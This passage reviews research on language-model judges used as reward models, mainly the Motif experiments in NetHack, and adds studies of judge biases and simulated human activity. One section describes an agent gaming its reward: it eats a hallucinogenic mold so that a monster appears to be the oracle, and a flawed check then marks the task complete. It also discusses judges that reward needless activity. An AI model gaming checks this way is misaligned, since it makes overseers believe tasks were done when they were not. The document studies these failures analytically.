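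*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using official statistics. The paper distinguishes factual knowledge, such as the capital of England, from probabilistic knowledge, such as the proportion of computer science graduates who are women. The researchers drew questions from ten large datasets on the US population, covering health, work, spending and crime. One question was whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana. They compared the survey result with the probability the model gave to "yes", or with how often it answered "yes" when asked repeatedly. The models performed poorly overall.

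This test is strict and may miss some of what a model knows. If 20 percent of a group has done something, a model that knows this might still answer "no" every time, because "no" is the best guess about any one person, and it would then fail. *OpenEstimate* (2025) instead asked models to estimate 178 real-world statistics and state their uncertainty. Their estimates were often no better, and sometimes worse, than estimates based on a handful of people sampled from the population, but they were still more useful than no prior information.

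### Simulated days

The closest recent counterpart to the lifetime comparison is *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which models simulate ordinary days. The researchers recorded a shared office with 11 cameras for a working week and sorted what people were doing into six categories, including using a computer, talking, eating and taking a break. They then had GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 simulate the five people who had been there most.

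When the models chose the activities themselves, the way they divided the day differed from the recordings by 0.19 to 0.24 on a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The gap was about the same whether the prompt described the person in detail or gave only a name and pronouns. It shrank to 0.01 when the researchers supplied each person's actual statistics, which is unsurprising because those statistics came from the same recordings.

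Real days contained about 27 switches between activities, and the days the models planned unaided contained 11 to 15 fewer. This gap is consistent with the models omitting small interruptions, as people do when they describe a day, but the simulation may also have contributed because it had the models plan in episodes lasting from one minute to tens of minutes. When the models were given the statistics, they planned 32 to 38 switches too many. The overall divergence also does not show which activities received too much time, so it is evidence of poor estimation but not specifically of a preference for salient events.

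A smaller experiment suggests the same gap in quiet moments. *Synthetic Data Generation for Screen Time and App Usage* (2025) had a model generate logs of a person's phone use. None of the eight logs reproduced the pattern of pauses in real phone use, where most pauses lasted between 1 and 100 seconds. One log contained more than 42 hours of use in a single day.

Developers of larger simulations have responded by adding outside data. *GenWorld* (2026) lets a policy derived from a language model choose the activities but draws their start times and durations from a national time-use survey, because schedules written by a model alone were often unrealistic. Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026) warn in *CityReal* that uncalibrated agents reproduce the model's assumptions about behavior rather than the population's habits. They added short notes to the agents' prompts, revised them until the simulated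 population moved closer to real statistics, and obtained a close match with Japan's 2021 time-use survey. This required no retraining, so at least some of the error could be corrected through the prompt.

Unaided models sometimes succeed. *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared generated diaries with a household travel survey and found them at least as realistic as those of two classical models. Trips to work and school may be easier to generate realistically than pauses and interruptions, because they are easy to infer from a person's age and job.

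### Generated stories are not especially dramatic

Recent comparisons suggest that language models write less dramatic stories than people do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply exaggerated whatever is salient in text. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) mapped the relationships between characters in science fiction and found that models favored friendly, close-knit groups and wrote less dramatic relationships than human writers did. *Style over Story* (2025) cites earlier studies in which generated stories fell short in suspense and surprise.

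Generated stories are exaggerated in other ways. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found their characters more stylized and more likely to change during the story, for example from sad to joyful. According to *Echoes in AI* (2025), generated plots move too fast and reuse the same elements, even across different models. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with human writers on the same prompts and found that the strongest models in particular converged on a generic narrative. Telling the models what to avoid and making their word choice more random did not help much.

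Stories do not measure how often things happen, and the human stories in these comparisons were full of unusual events. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a language model simply exaggerates the patterns in its training text. Later training to be helpful and agreeable may well have made the models' stories less dramatic, although these studies did not isolate the cause. For rewards, the more worrying possibility is that a model favors standard milestones over routine work, which could happen even if it does not favor suspense.

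### Judgments that depend on importance

There is less evidence on weighing. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) had models judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models made more mistakes when frequency patterns in the data pointed to the wrong answer, and models with extra training on this kind of task were more susceptible. Frequency in text can therefore affect judgments that aren't about frequency. *CogBias* also cites earlier work in which salient but irrelevant details in a prompt easily distracted models.

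*XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people divide their time, comes somewhat closer to the question of importance. The researchers gave five language models the gender, age, race, education and income of 4,307 respondents to the American Time Use Survey, and asked the models to divide each respondent's 1,440-minute day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. They then fitted the same mathematical model to the real and generated days to estimate how much each of these characteristics, and marital status, affected the division of time.

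People with a spouse at home spent relatively more time on the "everything else" category, which presumably contains most housework and childcare. The models mostly understated this shift, and GPT-4o showed almost none of it relative to work or sleep. However, the prompt did not mention marital status, so the models could at best have guessed it from the other details. The prompt also told them to maximize happiness, while the survey recorded what people actually did. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models gave too little weight to the routine work of running a household. The models, which also included Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3, were already well behind the best available when the study appeared.

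## How could a skew in text become a skew in rewards?

### Frequency is not value

The strongest objection to this idea is that how often people write about something doesn't show how much they value it. People write about murder far more than about hugging, but nobody would expect a language model to rate murder higher. Writers also make their attitudes toward events clear, and a model learns those attitudes along with how often the events are mentioned. So a model would not necessarily reward an event that people overreport.

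Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, came close to testing this. They had ten open reward models, of the kind developers use to train chatbots, score every entry in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. One model ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top and "murdering", "murderers" and "massacres" near the bottom.

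Frequency still had some effect. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the greatest thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for each word's emotional tone. The link remained in five models for "greatest" and in eight for "worst". They suspect that reward models pick up word frequencies from the language models they are built on. The effect was found in single words without context, so it is weak evidence about events, and it was not enough to give "murder" a high score.

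The objection therefore rules out the simplest mechanism, in which models reward whatever they have read about most. At least four less direct mechanisms remain possible, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could check.

### Steps without a caption

A judge cannot reward behavior that is missing from the text it reads. NetHack shows a message on only 10 to 20 percent of its screens, and the judge that Klissarov and colleagues used saw only these messages. When two messages were identical, for example because both were empty, the researchers recorded a tie without asking the model. An empty message gets the same score whether the player is sensibly resting at low health or walking in circles.

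If this route operates, the judgment should stay the same when the events change but the description does not. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran this kind of test on a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and check eligibility before issuing a refund. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs. Four of the six types of fault, such as skipping the eligibility check, did not change the final reply to the customer. A model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it could not tell the two apart.

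When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all the faults of these four types and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. Like upkeep, the skipped check is routine, necessary and absent from the summary. The model could recognize the fault, and a far more capable judge would have done no better from the reply alone.

### Routine acts and undecided judges

Writers seldom say what a drink of water or a repaired fence is worth. A judge comparing two such acts may have little evidence and may rate them equal or choose almost at random, and either response affects the reward.

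For a tie, the method of Klissarov and colleagues adjusts the rewards to minimize

−½ [log P(a over b) + log P(b over a)]

This is smallest when both probabilities are one half, which means the two rewards are equal. An act that the judge repeatedly ties with dull messages therefore gets about the same reward as those messages. The researchers also set their threshold at the median score, so anything in the lower half received no reward.

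Random choices have a different effect, because the gap between two rewards depends on how consistently the judge picks one caption over the other. If the judge identifies the better of two routine acts 55 times in 100, the gap is 0.2. If it picks the more striking of two other events 95 times in 100, the gap is 2.9, almost 15 times as large. Random answers pull a routine act's reward toward the middle of the scale, not the bottom, so we should expect them to produce indifference among routine acts rather than dislike of them.

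If this is happening, then on routine pairs the judge should choose "neither" more often than on striking pairs, or reverse its choice more often when the two captions swap places. Reversals are common in small judges. In *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63 percent of the pairs of English answers it judged. The test did not compare routine content with striking content.

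### Longer and more polished descriptions

A dramatic event often takes more words to describe than a dull one. If a judge scores longer descriptions higher, it will tend to score dramatic events higher too, even if drama itself has no effect on its scores. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that their judge, Llama 2, had a general bias toward longer messages, and they warned that this bias could make the reward worse.

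Newer judges vary in how they respond to length and formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, the content was the same, but one answer used markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other.

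| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Two people who rated 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Those judges therefore favor markdown much more than any gain in readability would justify.

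The effect of length is not as consistent. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a GPT-5 judge gave lower scores to customer-service agents that wrote more, after the researchers controlled for the agent and the scenario. KC padded answers by repeating sentences, and this misled the small judge in 3 of 40 English verdicts and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. So a designer needs to test the particular model to find out whether it has a length bias.

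Judges also tend to favor conventional wording, and this preference is more closely connected to reporting bias. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and text that resembles much of the training data usually has low perplexity. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that judges based on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored sentences with high probability under a model higher than humans did. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found the same bias when GPT-4 scored summaries. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), nearly all the judges rated low-perplexity answers higher, regardless of who wrote them.

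That last paper proposes that models favor their own writing because it is familiar. Familiarity can't be the only reason, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still clearly preferred their own outputs on a coding benchmark, even among the outputs with the lowest perplexity. A preference for familiar wording also need not favor dramatic events. "You eat the apple" is as conventional as "You kill the goblin", and an unusual disaster might be rated lower because it has no stock phrase.

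If the language model has any of these preferences, rewriting a caption would change the reward even if the event stayed the same. Although an agent can't rewrite its captions, it can seek out events whose captions earn higher rewards.

### Judges that mistake activity for progress

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern, called "effort bias", in models that judge whole runs. The judges compared pairs of runs by agents that call tools, such as a search engine or a weather service. When the available tools were irrelevant to the request, judges often marked down an agent that simply answered and favored one that made unnecessary calls. When a tool failed, they tended to credit an agent for trying again, even if it repeated exactly the same call.

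This is the most direct recent evidence that judges can reward busyness in agents. But it comes from an analysis of the judges' errors, and Wang and colleagues do not say how often each error occurred. In the pairs with irrelevant or unavailable tools, GPT-5 chose the better run 70 percent of the time and the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, 76 percent. These figures do not isolate the effect of busyness, because the better and worse runs had almost the same average length and many of the worse ones contained other faults, such as claiming to have used a tool. KC describes a cleaner test that pads a correct run with redundant steps, but has reported results only for ordinary text.

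If judges do favor effort, they favor a trait that tends to accompany failure. In *WorldBench* (2026), agents' success rates generally fell as their runs grew longer, although harder tasks probably account for part of the decline.

### Stories and milestones

A model also learns from stories which events count as progress. Some researchers have used this deliberately. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) trained a model on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's series that contrasts bad behavior with good. The model could then judge descriptions of behavior from other sources without further training. *Story Shaping* (2023) extracts the important objects, places and actions from an example story and uses them to reward an agent. These rewards visibly changed the agents' behavior without making them worse at completing the task.

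*Story Shaping* treats the abstractness of stories as an advantage, because an agent can still follow a story when the details differ. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) cautions that stories may not contain enough detail for behavior such as driving a car. Both points seem right, because a story is a good guide to the order of the milestones, but storytellers leave out most of the routine steps between them.

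Klissarov and colleagues published a transcript that may be an example of this route. Llama 2 had to compare the message "It's solid stone" with one about a staircase up and an orcish helmet. It chose the second message, reasoning that the staircase offered a chance to descend deeper into the dungeon, which is the player's goal. But a staircase up leads back toward the surface. The model seems to have associated stairs with progress in either direction, though a single transcript can't rule out that it simply misread the message.

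If the preference for milestones comes from stories, a judge should still prefer a milestone when the prompt makes it useless, such as a third pickaxe for a player who is about to starve. The preference should also weaken if the experimenters replace familiar names with invented words, because the model has read no stories in which a "blicket" is treasure.

### Selection at three stages

Routine events can drop out at three stages. Writers may omit them from the text that later trains the model. The captions given to the judge may also omit them. If a caption does mention them, the judge may still assign it little value.

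Game designers belong to the second group, although they wrote their messages for human players long before anyone used them as captions. NetHack displays a message when a door opens but usually not when the player takes another step across an empty room. The messages cover more than dramatic moments, including when the player bumps into a wall or is starving. The designers' selection may even help an agent when it reflects what a player needs to know.

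The skews from each stage compound. Let c(e) be the chance that a caption mentions an event of kind e, and j(e) the average reward the judge gives when it does. If unmentioned events earn no reward, each occurrence earns c(e) × j(e) on average. What writers chose to report affects j(e), because it shaped what the judge learned.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the captions mention every fight but only one meal in five, and the judge gives a reward of 0.4 for each mentioned fight and 0.1 for each mentioned meal. The judge's rewards favor fights by 4 to 1, but the agent earns on average 0.4 per fight and 0.02 per meal, a ratio of 20 to 1. If the designer corrected the judge to reward both equally, the agent would still earn five times as much per fight as per meal.

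However, captions don't have to favor salient events. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, built a simple judge that takes as input the task and 48 evenly spaced screenshots of an agent using a phone. With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, its verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded matched human labels in 90.9 percent of 931 runs, as good as or better than more elaborate judges. Because the screenshots were evenly spaced, dull moments were as likely to be included as exciting ones. The judge also had an explicit goal to check, unlike a judge asked only to reward good play.

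### A quiet success and a busy failure

An invented example shows how much harm captions can do even with an impartial judge. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. A quiet policy finishes the task and produces 20 captioned events along the way. A busy policy fails but produces 150. Every captioned event pays 0.1, all other steps pay nothing, and finishing the task pays a bonus B at the last step. Without discounting, the returns are:

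Quiet: 20 × 0.1 + B = 2 + B

Busy: 150 × 0.1 = 15

The quiet policy scores higher only if B is greater than 13. With a bonus of 1, the reward Crafter gives for an achievement, the busy policy scores 15 and the quiet policy scores 3. The judge in this example does not reward striking events more than others. If it did, giving 0.2 for each of the busy policy's events, the bonus would have to exceed 28.

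Discounting makes this worse because the bonus arrives at the end. If the events are spread evenly and we compare the returns from the first step, the bonus has to exceed about 22 with γ = 0.999 and about 30,000 with γ = 0.99.

If the rewards are raw scores from the Bradley-Terry formula, the judge can't realistically supply the bonus itself by giving a very high score to a message such as "Task complete". That message would have to score 13 points more than the others, so the judge would pick an ordinary message over it only about twice in a million comparisons. No realistic number of comparisons could establish a gap that large.

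Two published designs would reverse the result. In one, Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode. If the busy policy's 150 events are ten messages that appear 15 times each, its return falls from 15 to about 1.2. The quiet policy earns 2 without any bonus if its 20 messages are all different. The drawback is that the tenth meal would earn a thousandth as much as the first, even if the agent needed it.

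*LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, gives a reward of 0.005 for each tool call, up to 0.15, but multiplies this by the score for the final answer. If we treat the captioned events as tool calls and score a correct answer as 1, the quiet policy receives 1.1 and the busy one receives nothing. This method requires a final answer that a person or model can grade. An agent that has to survive or look after a household may never produce one.

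### Rival explanations

An agent may chase dramatic events because the prompt asked for them, rather than because of reporting bias. In their standard prompt, Klissarov and colleagues told the judge to prefer a higher score and gave killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as examples, so a preference for those events is unsurprising. The agent still played well when they tried a prompt without these hints. On one difficult task, however, rewording the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning led to completely different behavior. A skew that comes from the training text should persist across many neutral wordings of the prompt.

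Chat training could also cause the skew, because it teaches models to prefer answers that sound helpful, positive or thorough. Researchers could test this by comparing a chat model with the same model before chat training. A skew that appears only in the chat model would suggest that chat training caused it. There is some evidence that both stages of training matter. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model ranked words more alike than expected from their leaderboard positions.

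A simple length or style bias would disappear if all captions had the same length and format. Experimenters can also test for style bias by putting wrong answers in professional formatting and right ones in plain text, as *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) does. Such tests are necessary even with a stronger judge, since *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several biases.

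The judge may also lack knowledge of the game. When Klissarov and colleagues asked an older model, FLAN-T5, about NetHack, it misidentified the game as a first-person shooter. If adding the rules to the prompt removes the skew, missing knowledge was at least part of the cause. But this explanation overlaps with reporting bias, because players rarely write about why resting matters, and a model may not learn it as a result.

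Agents can take unnecessary actions even when the judge is unbiased. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two language-model agents and found that 68 percent of their tool calls could have been deleted or merged with others. It attributes this mainly to training that rewards a correct final answer and does not penalize extra calls. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without the language-model reward.

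The clearest sign of reporting bias would be that, across many events that contribute equally to the task, the ones people overreport most receive the largest rewards. This should hold even when the captions are equally long and the judge has access to the rules.

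## What did an agent rewarded by a language model pursue in NetHack?

NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters, retrieves an amulet from the bottom and carries it back to the surface. Each game has a new dungeon, and a player who dies has to start over. Klissarov and colleagues applied Motif to NetHack, a method that turns a language model's choices between game messages into a reward. The agent trained on this reward fought and explored a great deal, but it also survived longer than an agent trained on the game's own score. If the reward had mostly favored striking messages, we would expect the agent to have chased fights and discoveries and died early.

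### From half a million comparisons to a reward

The researchers started with a standard agent that learned from the game score, and saved about 10 million screens from games it played at different stages of its training. They drew 500,000 pairs of screens and gave the messages from each pair to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The prompt asked the model to summarize what it knew about NetHack, analyze both messages, and then pick one or neither, an option that reduced the noise from forced guesses. The model gave a usable answer for about 90 percent of the pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest.

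Screens without a message must have been much rarer in these pairs than in ordinary play. At most 20 percent of screens in the game show a message, so two screens drawn at random would both lack one at least 64 percent of the time. But Klissarov and colleagues report that the two messages were identical in only 5 to 10 percent of pairs. The judge therefore mostly compared screens that showed a message.

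The reward model is a small network that reads a message letter by letter and has no other information about the game. The researchers adjusted its output in three ways before giving it to the agent:

reward(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

Here r(m) is the network's score for message m, and N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode so far. r already includes the first adjustment, in which the researchers rescaled the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This sets a zero point for the scores, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not determine.

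The second adjustment, the threshold at the median, reduces noise but gives the worst messages the same reward as merely dull ones, so no message carries a penalty. The exact threshold made little difference to the game score.

The third adjustment, the count, was essential because without it the agent fell into endless loops. The judge's preferences encouraged the agent to interact with armor and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, but they did not account for the agent's set of actions, which gave it no way to use those items. As a result, the agent kept pursuing things it could not achieve.

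The reward for a message is divided by the cube of the number of times it has appeared, so the second appearance gives an eighth of the first reward and the third gives a twenty-seventh. All repeats together add only about 20 percent to the first reward, since 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … comes to about 1.2. An agent therefore gets more reward by producing many different well-rated messages than by producing the best one repeatedly.

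The count also depends on exact wording. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" are counted separately, while every door that opens produces the same message, "The door opens." Killing ten kinds of monster can therefore earn about eight times as much reward as opening ten doors, even if the language model scores each kill and each door equally. This advantage for fighting comes from the count and the wording of NetHack's messages, not from the language model.

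### Which messages paid

Klissarov and colleagues published 22 of the messages that the reward model rated highest under their standard prompt, which named kills, gold and stairs as examples of good play.

| Kind of message | Entries | Example | Mentioned in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening up new areas | 6 | "You find a hidden passage." | Only the stairs |
| Fighting | 7 | "You kill the newt!" | Killing monsters |
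| Objects and food | 4 | "You see here a runed dagger." | Only gold |
| Growth and health | 2 | "Welcome to experience level 3." | No |
| Other | 3 | "It's a wall." | No |

The prompt can explain the rewards for kills, gold and stairs. It does not mention doors, boulders or hidden passages, but rewarding these also makes sense, because an agent that opens doors is likely to find something behind them. The researchers call such rewards anticipatory. The agent receives them for steps that usually lead to progress, so it does not have to discover the connection itself. The judge also rewarded some messages connected with staying alive. Two of the messages in the food group offer the player a corpse to eat, and another top message is "You feel healthy!"

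Only a few entries look like salience skew. The clearest is "The black naga hatchling bites!", which reports an injury to the player but is on the same list as "You hit the black naga hatchling!" Rewarding both messages favors being in a fight, whether or not the player is winning. The message about the footsteps of a guard on patrol might be another case, since it is atmospheric and reports no achievement, though a knowledgeable judge could have good reason to rate it highly because experienced players know it suggests a vault of gold nearby.

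The message "It's a wall." looks more like noise, since it is neither dramatic nor useful. In a transcript that the researchers published, Llama 2 rated the very similar message "It's solid stone" no better than a blank one. The list shows the reward model's scores rather than Llama 2's choices, so the mistake could have arisen in the reward model, a small network that may generalize poorly from one spelling to another.

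The 16 lowest-rated messages are strong evidence against a simple preference for drama. They include messages about kicking a kitten and collapsing under a heavy load, and a question about whether to attack a peaceful character. All of these are striking, and the judge apparently rated them low because they were bad. The message "Everything looks SO boring now." is more ambiguous. It is NetHack's joking way of telling players that they have stopped hallucinating, which is usually good news. The low rating suggests that the judge or the network treated the joke as a literal statement, although one message is not enough to establish this.

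In the published lists, the top messages average about 5.5 words and the bottom ones about 5.9, so the judge's bias toward longer messages does not explain which messages reached the top. The bias may still have affected the many messages between these extremes.

The instructions had a much clearer effect, and a sentence or two could outweigh the preferences the judge had absorbed from its training text. With a prompt that favored combat, the reward model ranked "Really attack the little dog?" higher, although attacks on pets had been near the bottom under the standard prompt. The resulting agent killed 150 percent more monsters than an agent trained using a prompt without hints. A prompt that favored gold led to 106 percent more gold, and one that favored descending led to 17 percent more descents.

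### Longer lives and fewer dead pets

An agent that learned only from the message reward achieved a higher game score than one that learned from the score itself. Combining the two rewards raised the score further, but increasing the weight on the game score lowered the agent's score again. Agents trained with the message reward also reached the third and fourth levels of the dungeon in tasks where agents trained with the environment reward, alone or with a standard novelty bonus, never succeeded. The novelty bonus eventually did better on the easiest task, which was to reach the second level.

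The agent trained on the score hurried down the stairs, because new levels brought points and gold, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on messages killed more monsters, gained more experience and stayed alive longer. When this agent was also rewarded for the score, it went deeper and collected more gold but died sooner.

The agent's longer survival is the opposite of what we would expect if a preference for dramatic messages made it reckless. However, it does not show that the reward model favored caution. The rewards are almost never negative, and a living agent can keep collecting new messages, so the agent would have a reason to stay alive even if the reward model gave no weight to survival.

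The treatment of pets is similarly hard to interpret. Players start with a small dog or cat that helps them fight. The score-trained agent killed its pet in 99.4 percent of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters that the player could kill for points. The message-trained agent killed its pet in 33.4 percent of games, with a spread of 25 percentage points between training runs. Klissarov and colleagues see this as a sign that the reward captured human intuition. But the threshold had reduced the reward for the worst messages to zero, so the agent lost nothing directly by hurting its pet. Much of the difference may simply be because the message-trained agent didn't have the score's incentive to kill its pet.

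The game score is also a weak test for salience skew because it goes up when the player kills monsters, so a reward that gave too much weight to fights could raise it. Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, a later method that trains separate skills, note that agents can earn very high scores by staying near the surface and killing weak monsters. They tested whether agents reached landmarks that human players care about. Even with a reward designed for each task, agents trained with the original method reached the Gnomish Mines, a side branch of the dungeon, in only 9 percent of games and never reached the town inside them. An agent that received the task reward and the game score reached the Mines in 3.2 percent of games and also never reached the town. The message reward was therefore an improvement on the alternatives of the time, but it did not produce competent play.

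Early NetHack is a poor place to look for salience skew because the striking events are so often useful. Killing a newt makes the player stronger, and finding a hidden passage may be the only way forward. To detect a skew, researchers would need to compare events that contribute equally to progress but differ in how much people write about them. The published message lists were not designed for this comparison.

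### How much did the judge's opinion matter?

Klissarov and colleagues included a control that removes the judge and gives a reward of 1 for every message. It tests whether the agent benefits from any sign that something has happened, or only from signs of something good. Neither this control nor any of the novelty bonuses they tested was competitive with Motif or made meaningful progress on the hardest task, so seeking messages alone was not enough.

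The control does not show whether the judge rewarded good events or striking ones. A reward based only on how exciting each message sounds would also differ from a constant reward, and in early NetHack it might work nearly as well as the judge's reward. A more informative control would be to have people rate how exciting the messages are, without considering the goal, and train an agent on those ratings.

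A different comparison suggests that the language model's preferences contributed little. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) tested a reward that does not query a language model during training. The reward depends on how similar the sum of a message's word vectors is to that of a goal sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. With the same division by message counts, the agent matched Motif or came close. Without the counts, it failed completely on the three tasks tested.

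The word vectors also come from text, so this reward is not free of reporting bias. But it contains no judgment of what makes a good game of NetHack beyond its goal sentence. Much of Motif's success on these tasks could therefore have come from the goals in the prompt and from the counts. Word matching failed to separate two opposite goals that a language model could distinguish, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. The resulting agents behaved almost identically, because adding up words loses the meaning of "but do not".

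Zheng and colleagues' main contribution was ONI, a system that learns the reward while the agent plays. Motif needs a collection of screens in advance, which its researchers gathered at intervals while agents trained on the game score for a billion steps. ONI instead sends messages from the agent's current games to a language model and updates the reward as the answers return. The language model can usually process at most 0.04 percent of observations, but this is enough because early NetHack is so repetitive.

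The researchers tried three versions of the reward. The first stores the language model's label for each message, "helpful" or "unhelpful", and reuses it when the message appears again. The second trains a classifier on these labels, so it can also judge new messages. The third compares pairs of messages, as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on every task except the search for the oracle, described below. When the agents learned from the language model's reward alone, the classifier also did better than Motif on three of four measures of progress. Comparing pairs was not significantly better than using the classifier.

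This is surprising because graded preferences are supposed to be Motif's strength. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that divide long tasks into parts, explains that a language model's direct verdict may reliably detect success but is often too coarse to rank one state against all the alternatives. Yet in these tasks, giving the same reward for a few coins as for a rare treasure worked just as well as grading them. An exaggerated reward for the treasure would therefore probably not have done much harm either. The researchers expect finer distinctions to matter more later in the game, where messages are more varied.

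ONI's prompt addresses a problem close to salience skew by defining "helpful" for the judge as helpful for solving the game, not informative to the player. The same prompt gives the sound of someone counting money as an example of an extremely helpful message, so the designers added their own preference for hints of treasure.

An ablation by Zheng and colleagues shows why a reward model also needs to learn about uneventful moments. For the version that compares pairs, they tried storing each distinct message only once, so the blank message was as likely to be selected as any of about 70,000 others. The agent failed to learn. When they kept the repeats, so that blank messages came up as often as they do in play, the agent learned. The researchers suspect that removing the repeats left the model with too few comparisons involving common messages to estimate those messages' rewards reliably.

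An unreliable reward for blank screens would do little damage by itself, because the counts would reduce it almost to nothing within a few steps. The rescaling is a more likely cause. ONI sets the zero point at the average score over the agent's experience, which consists mostly of blank screens. If the model scores these too high, the average rises, and many useful messages fall below it and get no reward. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it does show that a collection with one copy of everything, where common events appear no more often than rare ones, can ruin a reward even when the judge stays the same.

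### Hallucinating the goal

The hardest task in the Motif experiments was to find the oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The environment gave a reward of 50 when the agent stood next to her. No method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations, but an agent with both the message reward and the environment reward succeeded in about 30 percent of games.

Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold. A hallucinating player sees monsters change into other characters, so the agent approached a monster without attacking it and waited for it to look like the oracle. The environment checked only whether a nearby character appeared to be the oracle, so it marked the task complete.

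The researchers called this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards produce acceptable behavior separately but unwanted behavior together. But the environment reward may have been flawed by itself. An agent trained only on that reward never found the oracle, real or imagined, so it had no opportunity to exploit the faulty check. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) emphasize that the check did not account for hallucination in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of unexpected behavior by AI systems. In their account, the language model's reward made the agent better at exploring, and therefore more likely to discover flaws that earlier agents missed.

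The decisive reward came from the environment and would have attracted any agent that could reach it, so reporting bias is not needed to explain this case. The message reward may still have helped the agent get there, since it rewarded two of the steps, kills and offers to eat a corpse. Hallucination also gives monsters random names in the game's messages, so ordinary encounters could have produced new wordings that were counted as new events. No experiment has separated these possible contributions.

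The behavior disappeared when the researchers reworded the judge's prompt. The new version had nearly the same meaning, but asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, referred to "messages" instead of "descriptions", and asked which one showed improvement toward the goal. With this prompt the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The researchers did not determine which change was responsible. They explain that new wording alters some of the model's preferences, which changes the reward and therefore what the agent learns.

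A small change could have a large effect here because the task has two very different solutions. If the reward for stairs rises a little, the agent may leave the first level before it discovers what yellow molds do, and its later training will build on what it finds below. On the score task, where many kinds of behavior earn points, the same rewording made no significant difference. The sensitivity to wording also counts against reporting bias as the explanation, since reporting bias should persist when "description" is changed to "message".

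The researchers then changed the check to count success only when the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still solved the task with both rewards, though less often. The original check also makes other results on this task hard to interpret. The 70-billion-parameter judge led agents to the "oracle" much more consistently than smaller versions of Llama 2 did, but the agents could have been hallucinating in some of those successes. For the same reason, ONI's lower success rate on the task does not necessarily mean that its agent played worse.

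### Judges that see more than messages

*MaestroMotif*, a later paper by members of the same group, gave the judge more context. The researchers wanted separate rewards for skills such as exploring a level, descending and trading with shopkeepers. Messages alone did not provide enough information, so they added the player's dungeon level and experience level, and how these had changed over the last 100 steps. Without the statistics, performance fell to almost 30 percent of its full value, and leaving out only the changes reduced it by a similar amount. The paper gives the example of a hungry player, whose caption is the same whether the player has just improved from fainting or just declined from being full.

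They also counted repetitions over only the last 20 steps instead of the whole episode, so an act could earn its full reward again later. They tightened the threshold so that, for most skills, only the top 15 percent of scores earned any reward. The complete system reached the Gnomish Mines in 46 percent of games and the oracle's level in 29 percent. These figures do not isolate the benefit of a better-informed judge, because several things had changed at once, including the use of generated code to choose between skills.

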